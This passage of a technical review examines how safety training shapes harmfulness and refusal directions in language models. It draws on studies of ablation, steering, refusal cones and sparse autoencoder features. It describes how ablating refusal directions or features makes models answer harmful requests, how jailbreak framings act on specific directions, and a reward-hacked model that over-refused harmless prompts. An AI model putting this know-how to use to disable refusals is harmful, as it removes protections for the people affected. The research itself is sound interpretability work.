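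The word "estimation" is also easy to misread. Training changes how closely the model's scores follow the divergence between preferred and dispreferred answers. It can't increase the divergence itself, which is a property of the dataset.

The preferred answer is refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones, so a model that has learned which answer is preferred for each prompt has in effect classified the prompts by harmfulness. Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, this implicit classifier gives each prompt's true safety label a probability above one half. Picking the more likely label would then classify every prompt correctly, but a probability of 0.51 would satisfy the theorem as well as 0.99.

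With compliance–refusal data, which pairs an answer that complies with one that refuses, the probability is at least as high as with ordinary preference data. Ordinary pairs often contrast two compliant answers of different quality, which provides little information about whether the prompt was harmful.

### From answers to hidden states

The theorem is about the probabilities of answers. Extending it to clusters of activations requires assumptions that don't follow from the loss. Training must come close to the optimum, and its effects must carry over to prompts outside the training data. The two groups of activations must also move apart, but a model can change its answers without widening the gap between the groups.

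The last layer shows why. A transformer computes the log-odds between two possible next tokens $a$ and $b$ as

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final activation after a rescaling step, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the output weights for the two tokens. Let $a$ be a word that opens a refusal and $b$ one that opens a helpful answer, and let $w_a - w_b$ have length 2. Before training, the log-odds are −1 for harmful prompts and −5 for harmless ones. The difference of 4 means that the two groups are 2 apart along this direction. After training, the log-odds are +5 and −5. If the output weights haven't changed, the groups must now be 5 apart. But if training has stretched $w_a - w_b$ from length 2 to length 5, the groups can still be 2 apart, with both shifted by the same 1.5 along the direction.

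The same ambiguity affects every earlier layer, since a later layer can amplify a gap without the gap growing. The theory gives even less reason to expect activations at earlier tokens to change. It therefore makes a strong prediction only about the last layer at the token just before the answer, provided that the output weights stay fixed. Its predictions elsewhere are much weaker.

Even there, the prediction has little to do with harm. If someone trained a model to answer cooking questions in French and all other questions in English, the cooking questions would separate from the rest at the same token, for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this token group by whether the model is about to refuse.

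### Distances before and after training

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest set of measurements in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. They started with base versions of Qwen2.5 and applied 22 training methods to each. They then took the last hidden state of each prompt's final token and measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the clusters for harmful and harmless prompts.

Nine of the methods are off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers already in a dataset, here the compliance–refusal data from the 2025 paper. Seven are on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just generated, and six combine the two. GRPO, the standard on-policy method in these experiments, samples four answers to each prompt and scores them with a separate reward model. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The new method, f-GRPO, treats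 the above-average answers as $D^+$ and the below-average ones as $D^-$, and estimates a divergence between them. Each new loss has six versions, one for each choice of divergence.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.48 | 1.16 |
| DPO | 5.77 | 2.95 |
| KTO | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| BCO | 8.53 | 9.36 |
| Six divergence losses, off-policy | 8.29–17.33 | 11.61–22.11 |
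| The same six, half off-policy and half on-policy | 9.74–18.04 | 10.96–20.08 |
| The same six, on-policy (f-GRPO) | 4.02–6.44 | 3.39–5.75 |
| GRPO | 4.62 | 0.66 |

All but one of the methods increased the distance, in most cases to more than twice the base model's. Because these experiments used a known base model and known data, they are better evidence of cause than comparisons between a developer's base and chat releases. They show that training a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones can widen the separation at the final token.

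The measured distances support the proposed mechanism less well. KTO and one of the six new losses both estimate total variation, but in the larger model KTO produced a distance of 5.99 and the new loss produced 13.46. In the smaller model the distances were 4.48 and 11.61. BCO and the new Jensen–Shannon loss agreed better in the larger model, at 8.53 and 9.14, but not in the smaller one, at 9.36 and 13.89. If the choice of divergence alone determined the separation, the distances in each pair should have matched. Something else must matter too, perhaps how strongly each loss continues to adjust the model on answers it already ranks correctly.

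The tables also give no error bars. The online summary of the 2025 paper reports distances of 4.10 for DPO, 4.25 for KTO and 11.77 for BCO in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, so the DPO figure differs by almost 40 percent between the two papers. In both, BCO produces a much larger distance than the other two methods, but small differences between methods shouldn't be given much weight.

Compliance–refusal data widened the separation more than ordinary preference data did, as the theory predicts. In the same summary, KLDO, a loss based on the KL divergence that the 2025 paper introduced, produced a distance of 9.19 in Qwen with compliance–refusal data and 3.34 with preference data. The difference was much smaller in a Llama 3.2 model, at 5.75 compared with 4.53. Haldar and colleagues take the stronger separation as support for their theory. However, we would equally expect this result if the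 distance mostly reflected how differently the model is about to begin its answers, because compliance–refusal pairs train exactly that difference.

### Why on-policy training separates less

On-policy training produced a smaller distance than off-policy training for all six divergences in both models. With the Jensen–Shannon loss in the larger model, for example, the distance was 4.47 on-policy and 9.14 off-policy. However, all six versions of f-GRPO, the on-policy method, separated the prompts more than DPO, another off-policy method, in the smaller model, and two did in the larger model.

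The mixed training is evidence against the idea that a model's own answers produce less separation than a dataset's answers. Half of its loss came from on-policy answers, yet its distances were about as large as those from purely off-policy training, and in the larger model four of the six distances were larger.

Off-policy and on-policy training differed in their feedback as well as their answers. Off-policy training used pairs in which one answer complied and the other refused. On-policy training used a small reward model trained on general preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that gives high scores to polite answers does not consistently train a model to treat harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. Isolating the effect of on-policy sampling would require a scorer that rewards refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones as reliably as the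 off-policy dataset does.

The distance fell only for GRPO in the smaller model, from 1.16 to 0.66, and this case fits the explanation. Haldar and colleagues attribute the poor results of on-policy training to reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in the reward model. In their example, the GRPO-trained model refused both to produce fake credit card numbers and to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. A model that opens every answer in the same way does not need to separate the two kinds of prompt at the final token.

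The same model failed against 98 percent of the adversarial prompts from AdvBench, which is hard to reconcile with it refusing everything. Either the model stopped refusing everything when attacked, or the evaluation counted some strangely worded refusals as successful attacks.

### Twelve models read at the words of the request

Llorente-Saguer found almost no widening. The study compared the base, instruction-tuned and refusal-ablated versions of four small models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The largest AUROC difference between the three versions of any model was 0.013 with directions optimised for AUROC, and 0.029 with simple differences in means. Larger Qwen3.5 models, up to 9 billion weights, also had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

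Near-perfect AUROCs leave little room for improvement, so a ceiling effect could hide growth in the separation. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to class averages about 3.0 standard deviations apart. Widening that gap by half would raise the AUROC by 0.017, to 0.999, a larger change than any of the four families showed with optimised directions. Under the same assumption, DPO widened the gap by 53 percent in the larger Qwen2.5 model and 59 percent in the smaller one. The base version of Gemma-3 had the lowest AUROC in the study, 0.970, so its aligned version can't have exceeded 0.983, which means the gap grew by at most 13 percent.

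The calculation is rough, because the evaluation mixes several collections of prompts and their combined scores won't be normally distributed. The differences in means also have a wider range, so they have more room to grow. Still, a ceiling alone poorly explains why these results differ from the distances measured in Qwen2.5.

A better explanation is that the activations come from different tokens. Base models have no chat template, so Llorente-Saguer gave every model the bare prompt and took each coordinate's largest value across all tokens. These values mostly reflect how the model processes the words of the request. The distances in Qwen2.5 come from the final token, just before the answer begins.

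In the instruction-tuned models, these two ways of reading a layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart. To test how much these directions overlap, Llorente-Saguer projected the one found at the final token of the full chat prompt out of the activations. This lowered the AUROC at the final token by 0.19 to 0.40. The AUROC of the other reading changed by no more than 0.020, and that reading's difference in means kept at least 89 percent of its length. Training could therefore greatly increase the separation along the final-token direction with little effect on the other reading.

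The angle of the direction did change between the base and aligned models. The table gives the angles between the differences in means for the three versions of each model.

| Family | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned to refusal-ablated | AUROC lost by using the base direction in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 21° | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 11° | none |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 42° | 0.010 |
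| Gemma-3 | 73° | 26° | 0.057 |

The harmfulness direction can rotate without the separation widening. If every activation turns by the same angle, the distances between them stay the same, and a probe refitted to the turned activations works as well as the old one did before. In Gemma-3, the tuned model's own direction caught 75.1 percent of harmful prompts at 1 percent false positives, while the base model's direction caught 17.5 percent. Someone who reused the base model's probe and looked only at its score might wrongly conclude that alignment had damaged the model's representation of harm.

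The middle column of the table makes the rotations harder to attribute to safety training. Refusal ablation is a small edit to the weights that removes safety behaviour, yet in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 it rotated the direction slightly more than all of instruction tuning had. Each angle may also include noise, since every direction comes from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Comparing directions computed from separate halves of those prompts would show how large the noise is.

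### Olmo 3 across 39 checkpoints

Comparing two released models can't show when a change happened. Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. Their write-up is an exploratory post that was rejected by an automatic filter on the forum LessWrong. The stated reason was a rule against text written or edited by language models, which concerns the writing and not the experiments, but the results still deserve less weight than those of a reviewed paper. Maruyama and Pace have released their code, class averages and directions, so other researchers can check them.

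They took harmful prompts in seven categories, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime, from BeaverTails, and harmless ones from Alpaca. At each checkpoint they computed the vector from the harmless average to the harmful average at layer 15. They chose this layer because it gave the highest AUROC in the Instruct model, a choice that slightly favours the end of training.

On ordinary test prompts, AUROC was already above 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, when the network was close to random. Maruyama and Pace therefore had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. On the reworded prompts, AUROC started between 0.6 and 0.8, rose unevenly during pretraining, and settled at high values after post-training. They also tested Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, which keep the sentence structure of harmful requests but ask for something harmless.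 On these, AUROC started at about 0.5 to 0.7 and rose more steadily with training.

When the innocent prompts were also paraphrased, high scores reappeared early in training. Harmful and innocent prompts now differed in structure as well as meaning, and a probe could use the difference in structure to tell them apart. As a further control, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the training labels 20 times, and the average AUROC was 0.512, close to the expected 0.5. But a single score can mislead, because in late checkpoints individual runs scored far above or below 0.5 by chance. A structured activation space has a few strong axes, and random labels can happen to line up with them.

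The controlled scores suggest that most of the improvement in recognising harm came during pretraining. The distances between class averages are consistent with this, as they grew early in pretraining, then shrank, and were fairly stable after 100,000 to 200,000 steps. Post-training seems to have changed the orientation of the directions more than their length.

Separation could still have improved while the distance between the classes stayed stable, because the spread within each class shrank. If the distance halves while the standard deviation falls to a quarter, the Fisher ratio quadruples. In Olmo 3, however, the spread fell mainly in early and middle pretraining and had settled by the later checkpoints. It shrank almost equally for harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests a general tightening of the activation space that is not specific to harm.

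The sharpest late change in the harm directions came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Directions from neighbouring pretraining checkpoints resembled one another, as did those from the SFT, DPO and Instruct models, but the base model's directions differed clearly from the SFT model's. Reblitz-Richardson found the same timing for Olmo 3's moral directions, which shifted at SFT and then remained stable. The directions for all seven harm categories moved together, so SFT may have reorganised the whole space, including the harm directions. Prompts unrelated to safety would provide a useful comparison.

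Directions still transferred across the break. Those from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards separated harmful from harmless prompts in the post-trained models, and the post-trained models' directions did the same in checkpoints from about that step onwards. This test used the ordinary prompts, so shared vocabulary could explain part of the transfer.

Maruyama and Pace also steered the Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. Without steering, the model refused about 32 percent of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions made its output incoherent. Directions from step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly. Those from post-trained models had a much larger effect, and steering slightly towards harmfulness caused many more refusals. Steering away from harmfulness lowered refusals only a little.

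They suggest that alignment makes the model much more sensitive to these directions. If so, safety training would strengthen the link from recognising harm to refusing without needing to widen the separation. However, rotation could produce the same result. The Instruct model might respond weakly to a base direction because that direction no longer points the right way after SFT. Comparing the effects of steering each model with its own direction would distinguish the two explanations.

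### Wider at the answer, unchanged at the request

The results fit together if preference training increases the distance mainly near the point of response, and harmful and harmless prompts were already easy to tell apart before that training. The base models' distances support the second condition. For bell curves of equal spread, the larger Qwen2.5 base model's distance of 2.48 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999, and the smaller one's 1.16 corresponds to 0.984. DPO raises these AUROCs to more than 0.9999 and 0.9997. Even at the same token, a large increase in distance would therefore barely change the AUROC.

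This conversion is hard to reconcile with the plots of the Qwen2.5 base model, which show overlapping clusters. The base clusters may have had very different spreads, which would increase the Bhattacharyya distance even if their averages were close together. In that case, the base models were less separable than the conversion implies, and training contributed more to the separation.

The best evidence for the first half of the account is the contrast between token positions. Training increased the distance at the final token, especially when the data contrasted refusal with compliance, but Llorente-Saguer's measurement over the words of the request hardly changed. This half of the account also fits the finding in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that base models already detect harmfulness but tuned models write the refusal signal more strongly.

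If safety training mainly widens the gap at the response, undoing it should shrink that gap and leave the one at the request mostly intact. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. The results for the attacked models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* are harder to interpret, because a classifier that used only words came close to the probe's lowest scores.

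Safety training is not inevitably limited to widening the separation at the response. When a prompt is harmful, Chua and colleagues' method penalises low scores on the harmfulness direction as well as the refusal direction, so it is designed to act on the recognition signal. DPO, KTO and BCO have no such penalty, so any effect they have on recognition is a by-product of training on answers.

The account still depends on comparing different studies. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on safety data alone and measured only the final token. Llorente-Saguer used developers' own releases, whose training covered far more than safety, and read the final token of the chat prompt only in tuned models. A direct test would train one base model on compliance–refusal pairs. Before and after training, it would use the same template and matched prompts to measure the gap at the end of the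 instruction and at the end of the prompt. It should also train another copy of the model to answer harmful prompts in one language and harmless prompts in another, without refusing either. If the gap at the end of the prompt grew just as much in that copy, the widening would come from having to answer in two different ways and would not be evidence that safety training had strengthened the representation of harm.

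## How many directions there are

Any change that safety training makes to the distance between harmful and harmless prompts could lie along one direction or many. Researchers have reported a single refusal direction, cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, 11 directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and a harmfulness subspace built from 55 probes. These numbers are compatible because they are counts of different things: the dimensions that a set of activations spans, the directions that each control a behaviour, and the independent mechanisms that produce that behaviour.

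### Three ways to count

Real activations vary at least a little in every direction, so a plain count of dimensions says nothing useful. Effective rank gives more weight to directions with more variance. One common formula uses the variances $\lambda_i$ along perpendicular axes:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio for variances of 8, 1 and 1 is 100/66, or about 1.5 dimensions, while three equal variances would give 3. Stable rank, which divides the total variance by the largest one, gives 10/8, or 1.25, for the same data. Counting the axes needed to reach a chosen share of the variance gives one axis for 80 percent, two for 90 percent and three for 95 percent. A claim of "rank 1" therefore means little without the formula and any threshold used.

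The count also depends on which average researchers subtract first. Labunets subtracted the harmless average from each harmful prompt's activation, so the count includes the shift that all harmful prompts share. In the small OLMo 2 model, sets of 60 prompts had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. If harmful prompts shared a shift of 5 along one direction and also varied along ten others, with variance 1 in each, their stable rank would be 35/25, or 1.4, even though they differed from one another in ten ways.

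Effective rank doesn't measure control over refusal. A model could add up two coordinates of the activation and refuse if the total exceeds 4, with harmless prompts at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (3, 3). Ablating the first coordinate lowers a harmful prompt's total from 6 to 3, which stops the refusal. Ablating the second coordinate, or any direction between the two, also stops it. Infinitely many directions therefore control refusal in this model, even though it makes only one decision.

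Another model might refuse if either coordinate exceeds 1. Either of its two mechanisms can produce a refusal alone, so ablating one coordinate doesn't stop the model from refusing a harmful prompt. But the difference in means points along (3, 3), and ablating that direction moves a harmful prompt to (0, 0), which disables both mechanisms. An experimenter who ablated only the difference in means would see the same result in both models.

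### Refusal cones

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction with a method that can return only one direction per layer and token. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by their effects instead. Their algorithm starts from a random vector and adjusts it, without changing the model, to meet three goals. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

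Ablating these directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families did less collateral damage than ablating the difference in means. On TruthfulQA, where ablation lowers scores most, the average drop was about 40 percent smaller. Part of what the difference in means removes is evidently unrelated to refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone with $N$ dimensions consists of every combination of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

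$$R_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

In three dimensions, the cone is the corner of a box, with the three vectors as its edges. The weights can't be negative because that would include directions that work against refusal. To find a cone, the algorithm samples directions inside it, scores them and the edges on the same three goals, adjusts the edges, and makes them perpendicular again.

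Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it, and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, and this happened faster in smaller Qwen2.5 models. The number of dimensions a cone has therefore depends on how weak an effect still counts as control. Larger models may support larger cones because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight one).

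The model that adds two coordinates has a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one mechanism, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from a cone's dimension. We can't infer separate mechanisms from perpendicular edges either. Ablating one edge leaves the others unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

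*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar effect between two behaviours. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the safety direction also removed political censorship, although the safety and censorship directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.05. In DeepSeek and Phi models, the two behaviours were independent.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if ablating either one leaves the other equally visible in the activations $x^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$:

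$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

When the researchers penalized violations of these equations during the search, they still found several refusal directions, each with a clearly larger effect than a random vector. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar improvement. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

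The test does not fully support the conclusion. Suppose that five unrelated detectors each add to one total, and the model refuses when the total is high. Ablating one detector's direction leaves the other four unchanged, so the directions pass the test. Ablating more of them lowers the total further and stops more refusals, as in Gemma. The experiment is good evidence that several signals for refusal arise separately, but they could all feed a single decision. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment could also have missed mechanisms, because the search used the same target answers for every direction.

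### What safety fine-tuning moves

Cones describe a finished model, so they can't show which directions training changed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured the change itself. They recorded activations before and after safety fine-tuning and fitted the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ that best predict the new activation from the old one, $x$, as $Wx + b$. If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes the part of the change that depends on the input. They call the space spanned by this part the safety residual space. Leaving out $b$ makes sense because it shifts every prompt's activation equally.

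A standard decomposition splits $W - I$ into perpendicular directions with sizes $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Pan and colleagues measured the effective rank of $W - I$ with a threshold count, using the squares $\sigma_i^2$ in place of variances.

This is the most direct count available of what safety training changed, but the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, already had safety training. The count therefore covers only what further training against jailbreaks added. That training reduced the average harmfulness of answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

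With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, the rank was still rising at the last layer, perhaps because preference pairs lead to more varied answers. With both methods, a few directions accounted for most of the change.

In later layers, the largest, or dominant, direction predicted refusals well, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Pan and colleagues also wrote a jailbreak prompt and traced which of its words activated the directions at layer 14, and how much each direction contributed to the dominant one at layer 25.

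| Direction at layer 14 | Words that activated it | Contribution to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | the parts of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The dominant direction responded to the harmful subject of a request, while the smaller ones responded to how the request was presented. A fictional frame made refusal less likely, and a mention of ChatGPT, common in role-playing jailbreaks, made it more likely. The sixth direction matched a type of jailbreak that sets up an imaginary scenario and tells the model to begin by agreeing. When Pan and colleagues removed that direction, the model stopped refusing this type of jailbreak but still refused the others.

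This looks like several detectors feeding one decision, but one result doesn't fit. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions, the model refused less, as expected. But harmful prompts moved further from harmless ones along the dominant direction instead of closer. A high score on that direction was evidently not enough to make the model refuse.

The count also ignores how much activations vary along each input direction, because the sizes $\sigma_i$ measure only how strongly training changed that direction. Suppose training doubled the first coordinate and increased the second by 10 percent. By this measure, 99 percent of the change lies in the first. But if activations have 100 times as much variance along the second coordinate, the two changes are equally large in practice. The number of smaller directions probably also depends on how many kinds of jailbreak the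 training data contained. Pan and colleagues expect a higher rank with more diverse data.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The prompts in these studies are nearly all dangerous requests, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, questions that treat the model as human, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

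Although the 11 directions differ geometrically, steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and wrongly refusing harmless requests, with both kinds of refusal rising together. The wording differed by direction. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it say it was confused, and others produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

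The main steering results are weaker evidence of a common control than they look. In Gemma, steering raised refusals to 92–100 percent for requests that the model should decline and 93–100 percent for harmless ones. Any 11 vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike at that strength. Weaker steering produced the same general trade-off, although refusals rose more gradually along some of the directions unrelated to safety.

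Ablation is more informative. The table gives the share of refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after ablation. The mixed direction comes from prompts in all 11 categories.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual categories, range | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| Individual categories, median | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

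A shared component could explain the advantage of the mixed direction. Suppose each category's direction combines a common core with a part of its own, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the core, so ablating one leaves half of the core signal. Averaging the 11 directions mostly cancels their separate parts, so the average has a cosine of 0.96 with the core, and ablating it leaves only 8 percent of the core signal. If the 11 directions were instead perpendicular, with no common core, ablating their average would leave 91 percent of each category's signal.

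The low figures for individual categories are puzzling, however. The paper reports that ablating the safety direction made refusals on safety prompts collapse, yet this direction achieved only 1.8 percent in Gemma. Noise may have weakened the directions, since each came from only 32 prompts per class.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is another way to look for a common core. It learns many thousands of features, each with its own direction, and rebuilds every activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers can then switch off individual features.

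*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the features most associated with refusal comprised a small core shared by the 11 categories and a long tail that appeared in only one or a few. The core included features for harmful requests and prohibited content, while the tail included features for legal disclaimers and short "I don't understand" replies. Different mixtures of the same features could therefore produce different directions with similar effects.

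To test how such features interact, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the features that mattered most to refusal in seven categories of harm. Seven features were common to all the categories in Gemma 2 2B, and ten in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing these common features stopped more refusals in a category than suppressing the features specific to that category.

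The specific features mattered too, but they seem to act earlier. Suppressing them reduced the activity of the common features by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama, compared with 5 and 19 percent for a much larger set of random features. So concepts such as drugs or violence activate a small set of refusal features, which then lead to refusal.

The part of the direction that causes refusal may be smaller still. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines refusals of questions that a model can't answer. In that study, several features made up the refusal direction, but only one, which produced the opening word of the refusal, accounted for its causal effect.

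Some features may act as backups for others, which complicates the count. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same two models for minimal sets of features whose removal stops a refusal. Across 861 harmful prompts, these sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, of which 77 and 1,656 were inactive on the prompts in question. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect. Yet when the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts answered harmfully fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The likely explanation is that removing some features lets inactive ones switch on and restore the refusal.

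The same two models thus yield seven and ten features, respectively, with one search, and thousands and a hundred with another. Neither pair of numbers is a count of mechanisms. Many features in the larger sets were labeled as concerning punctuation and programming, but the automatic labels may just be poor. Still, because some features act as backups for others, ablating them one at a time will undercount, as in the model that refuses if either coordinate is high.

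### Kinds of harm

Most of this evidence concerns refusal, while the hypothesis is about harmfulness. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured the effective rank of the 55 probe directions. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the total.

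The setup made this result likely. Each probe compared 10 harmful prompts with 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, and the harmful prompts all came from one collection, so any difference in style between the two collections would appear in all 55 probes. Suppose each probe has a shared part of length 5 and its own part of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. A single direction then accounts for 96 percent of the probes' total squared length, even though they also contain 55 separate directions. The shared part could be harmfulness or the style of the collection. The probes' mean accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent on unfamiliar prompts.

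Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were again highly accurate, so the removed direction did not hold all the information distinguishing that kind of harm from the harmless prompts. With so few prompts, though, a probe can easily find a direction that separates them.

The causal test showed that the model relied little on any of these directions. Removing all 55 at once, at five layers, raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 89 to 91 percent. If refusals had depended on these directions, that share should have fallen. A subspace with a low effective rank may therefore describe the probes better than how the model recognises harm.

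### Why refusal might be narrow

The experiments by Labunets suggest a simpler reason for the low dimension of refusal than a unified concept of harm: safety data teach models to begin most refusals with the same few words. Training on the first word of an answer pushes the final activation towards that word's output direction. If every refusal begins with "I", all harmful prompts get much the same push. For the list of target words alone, the stable rank is exactly

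$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. It is 1 if all of them begin alike and 16 if they divide equally among 16 openings.

To test this, Labunets trained copies of the small OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. He compared the copies when each refused about 60 percent of the questions. More varied openings gave the refusal activations a higher stable rank and made ablating the difference in means less effective. Because the questions were harmless, the concentration must have come from the form of the answers and not from any concept of harm. The experiment used only one small model and added new refusals to the many it already had, but it's the best evidence so far that training data can change the number of dimensions.

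### One control or several mechanisms

The single refusal direction could still be either one control with many inputs or several mechanisms that one direction happens to summarise.

Studies of circuits, the parts of a network that carry a particular effect, mostly suggest that refusal has a single control. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors in three ways, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them, and traced which connections carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 percent of the effect, and the circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90 percent. A circuit traced with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10 percent of the effect. But they applied all three vectors at the same layer to change the same behaviour.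 They also traced the effects of steering, and an ordinary refusal might use other connections as well.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares circuits for refusing five categories of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit contains the most important fifth of the MLP output channels, and any two circuits share about 73 percent of their channels, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Some of that overlap may come from channels that matter for all answers, not just refusals.

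Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested the two readings against each other in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* and concluded in favor of separate circuits. In Gemma 2 9B, they compared refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. Ablating features for dangerous requests at a middle layer cut refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Ablating features for questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35 percent and left refusals of dangerous requests at 95 percent.

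Two inputs to one control would produce the same pattern, since cutting one input leaves the other intact. The researchers argue that the circuits are separate because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths. However, at the latest of the three layers they tested, ablating the features for dangerous requests also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as would be expected if the two signals merge late in the network. The drop to 35 percent is also partly a change of wording, because the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers. With only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, the differences between layers are uncertain.

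On balance, the evidence suggests that in chat models with 2 to 9 billion weights, many inputs feed a narrow control, with some backup routes. Larger models that reason before answering may differ. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusals while keeping the output coherent. The direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4 percent of refusals. One averaged over the model's reasoning removed 88 percent, but only by making the text incoherent.

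A better experiment would fix the projection onto the refusal direction and check whether anything else still affects refusal. It would use prompts that each trigger one kind of refusal, such as a request for help with fraud or a question about a person who doesn't exist. For each prompt, the experimenter would set the projection to the same series of values, hold it through all later layers, and record how often the model refuses. If this projection is the only control, the refusal rate at each value should be the same for every kind of prompt, including harmless ones. If there are several mechanisms, the model should still refuse some kinds of prompt at the value typical of harmless prompts. For example, in the model that refuses if either coordinate exceeds 1, ablating the direction of (3, 3) moves a prompt at (3, 0) to (1.5, −1.5), which the model still refuses.

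The rates would probably not match perfectly, because Chua and colleagues' reworded jailbreaks scored high on the refusal direction and the model answered them anyway. Running the test on one model before and after safety training would also show whether the training had merged separate mechanisms or strengthened an existing control.

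## Concentration in the weights

So far this report has counted directions in a model's activations. But training changes the weights, and a behaviour that depends on few directions may still depend on many weights. Experiments that remove weights suggest that alignment concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in few weights, but it doesn't seem to do the same for the ability to recognise harmful requests.

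### Few directions and few weights

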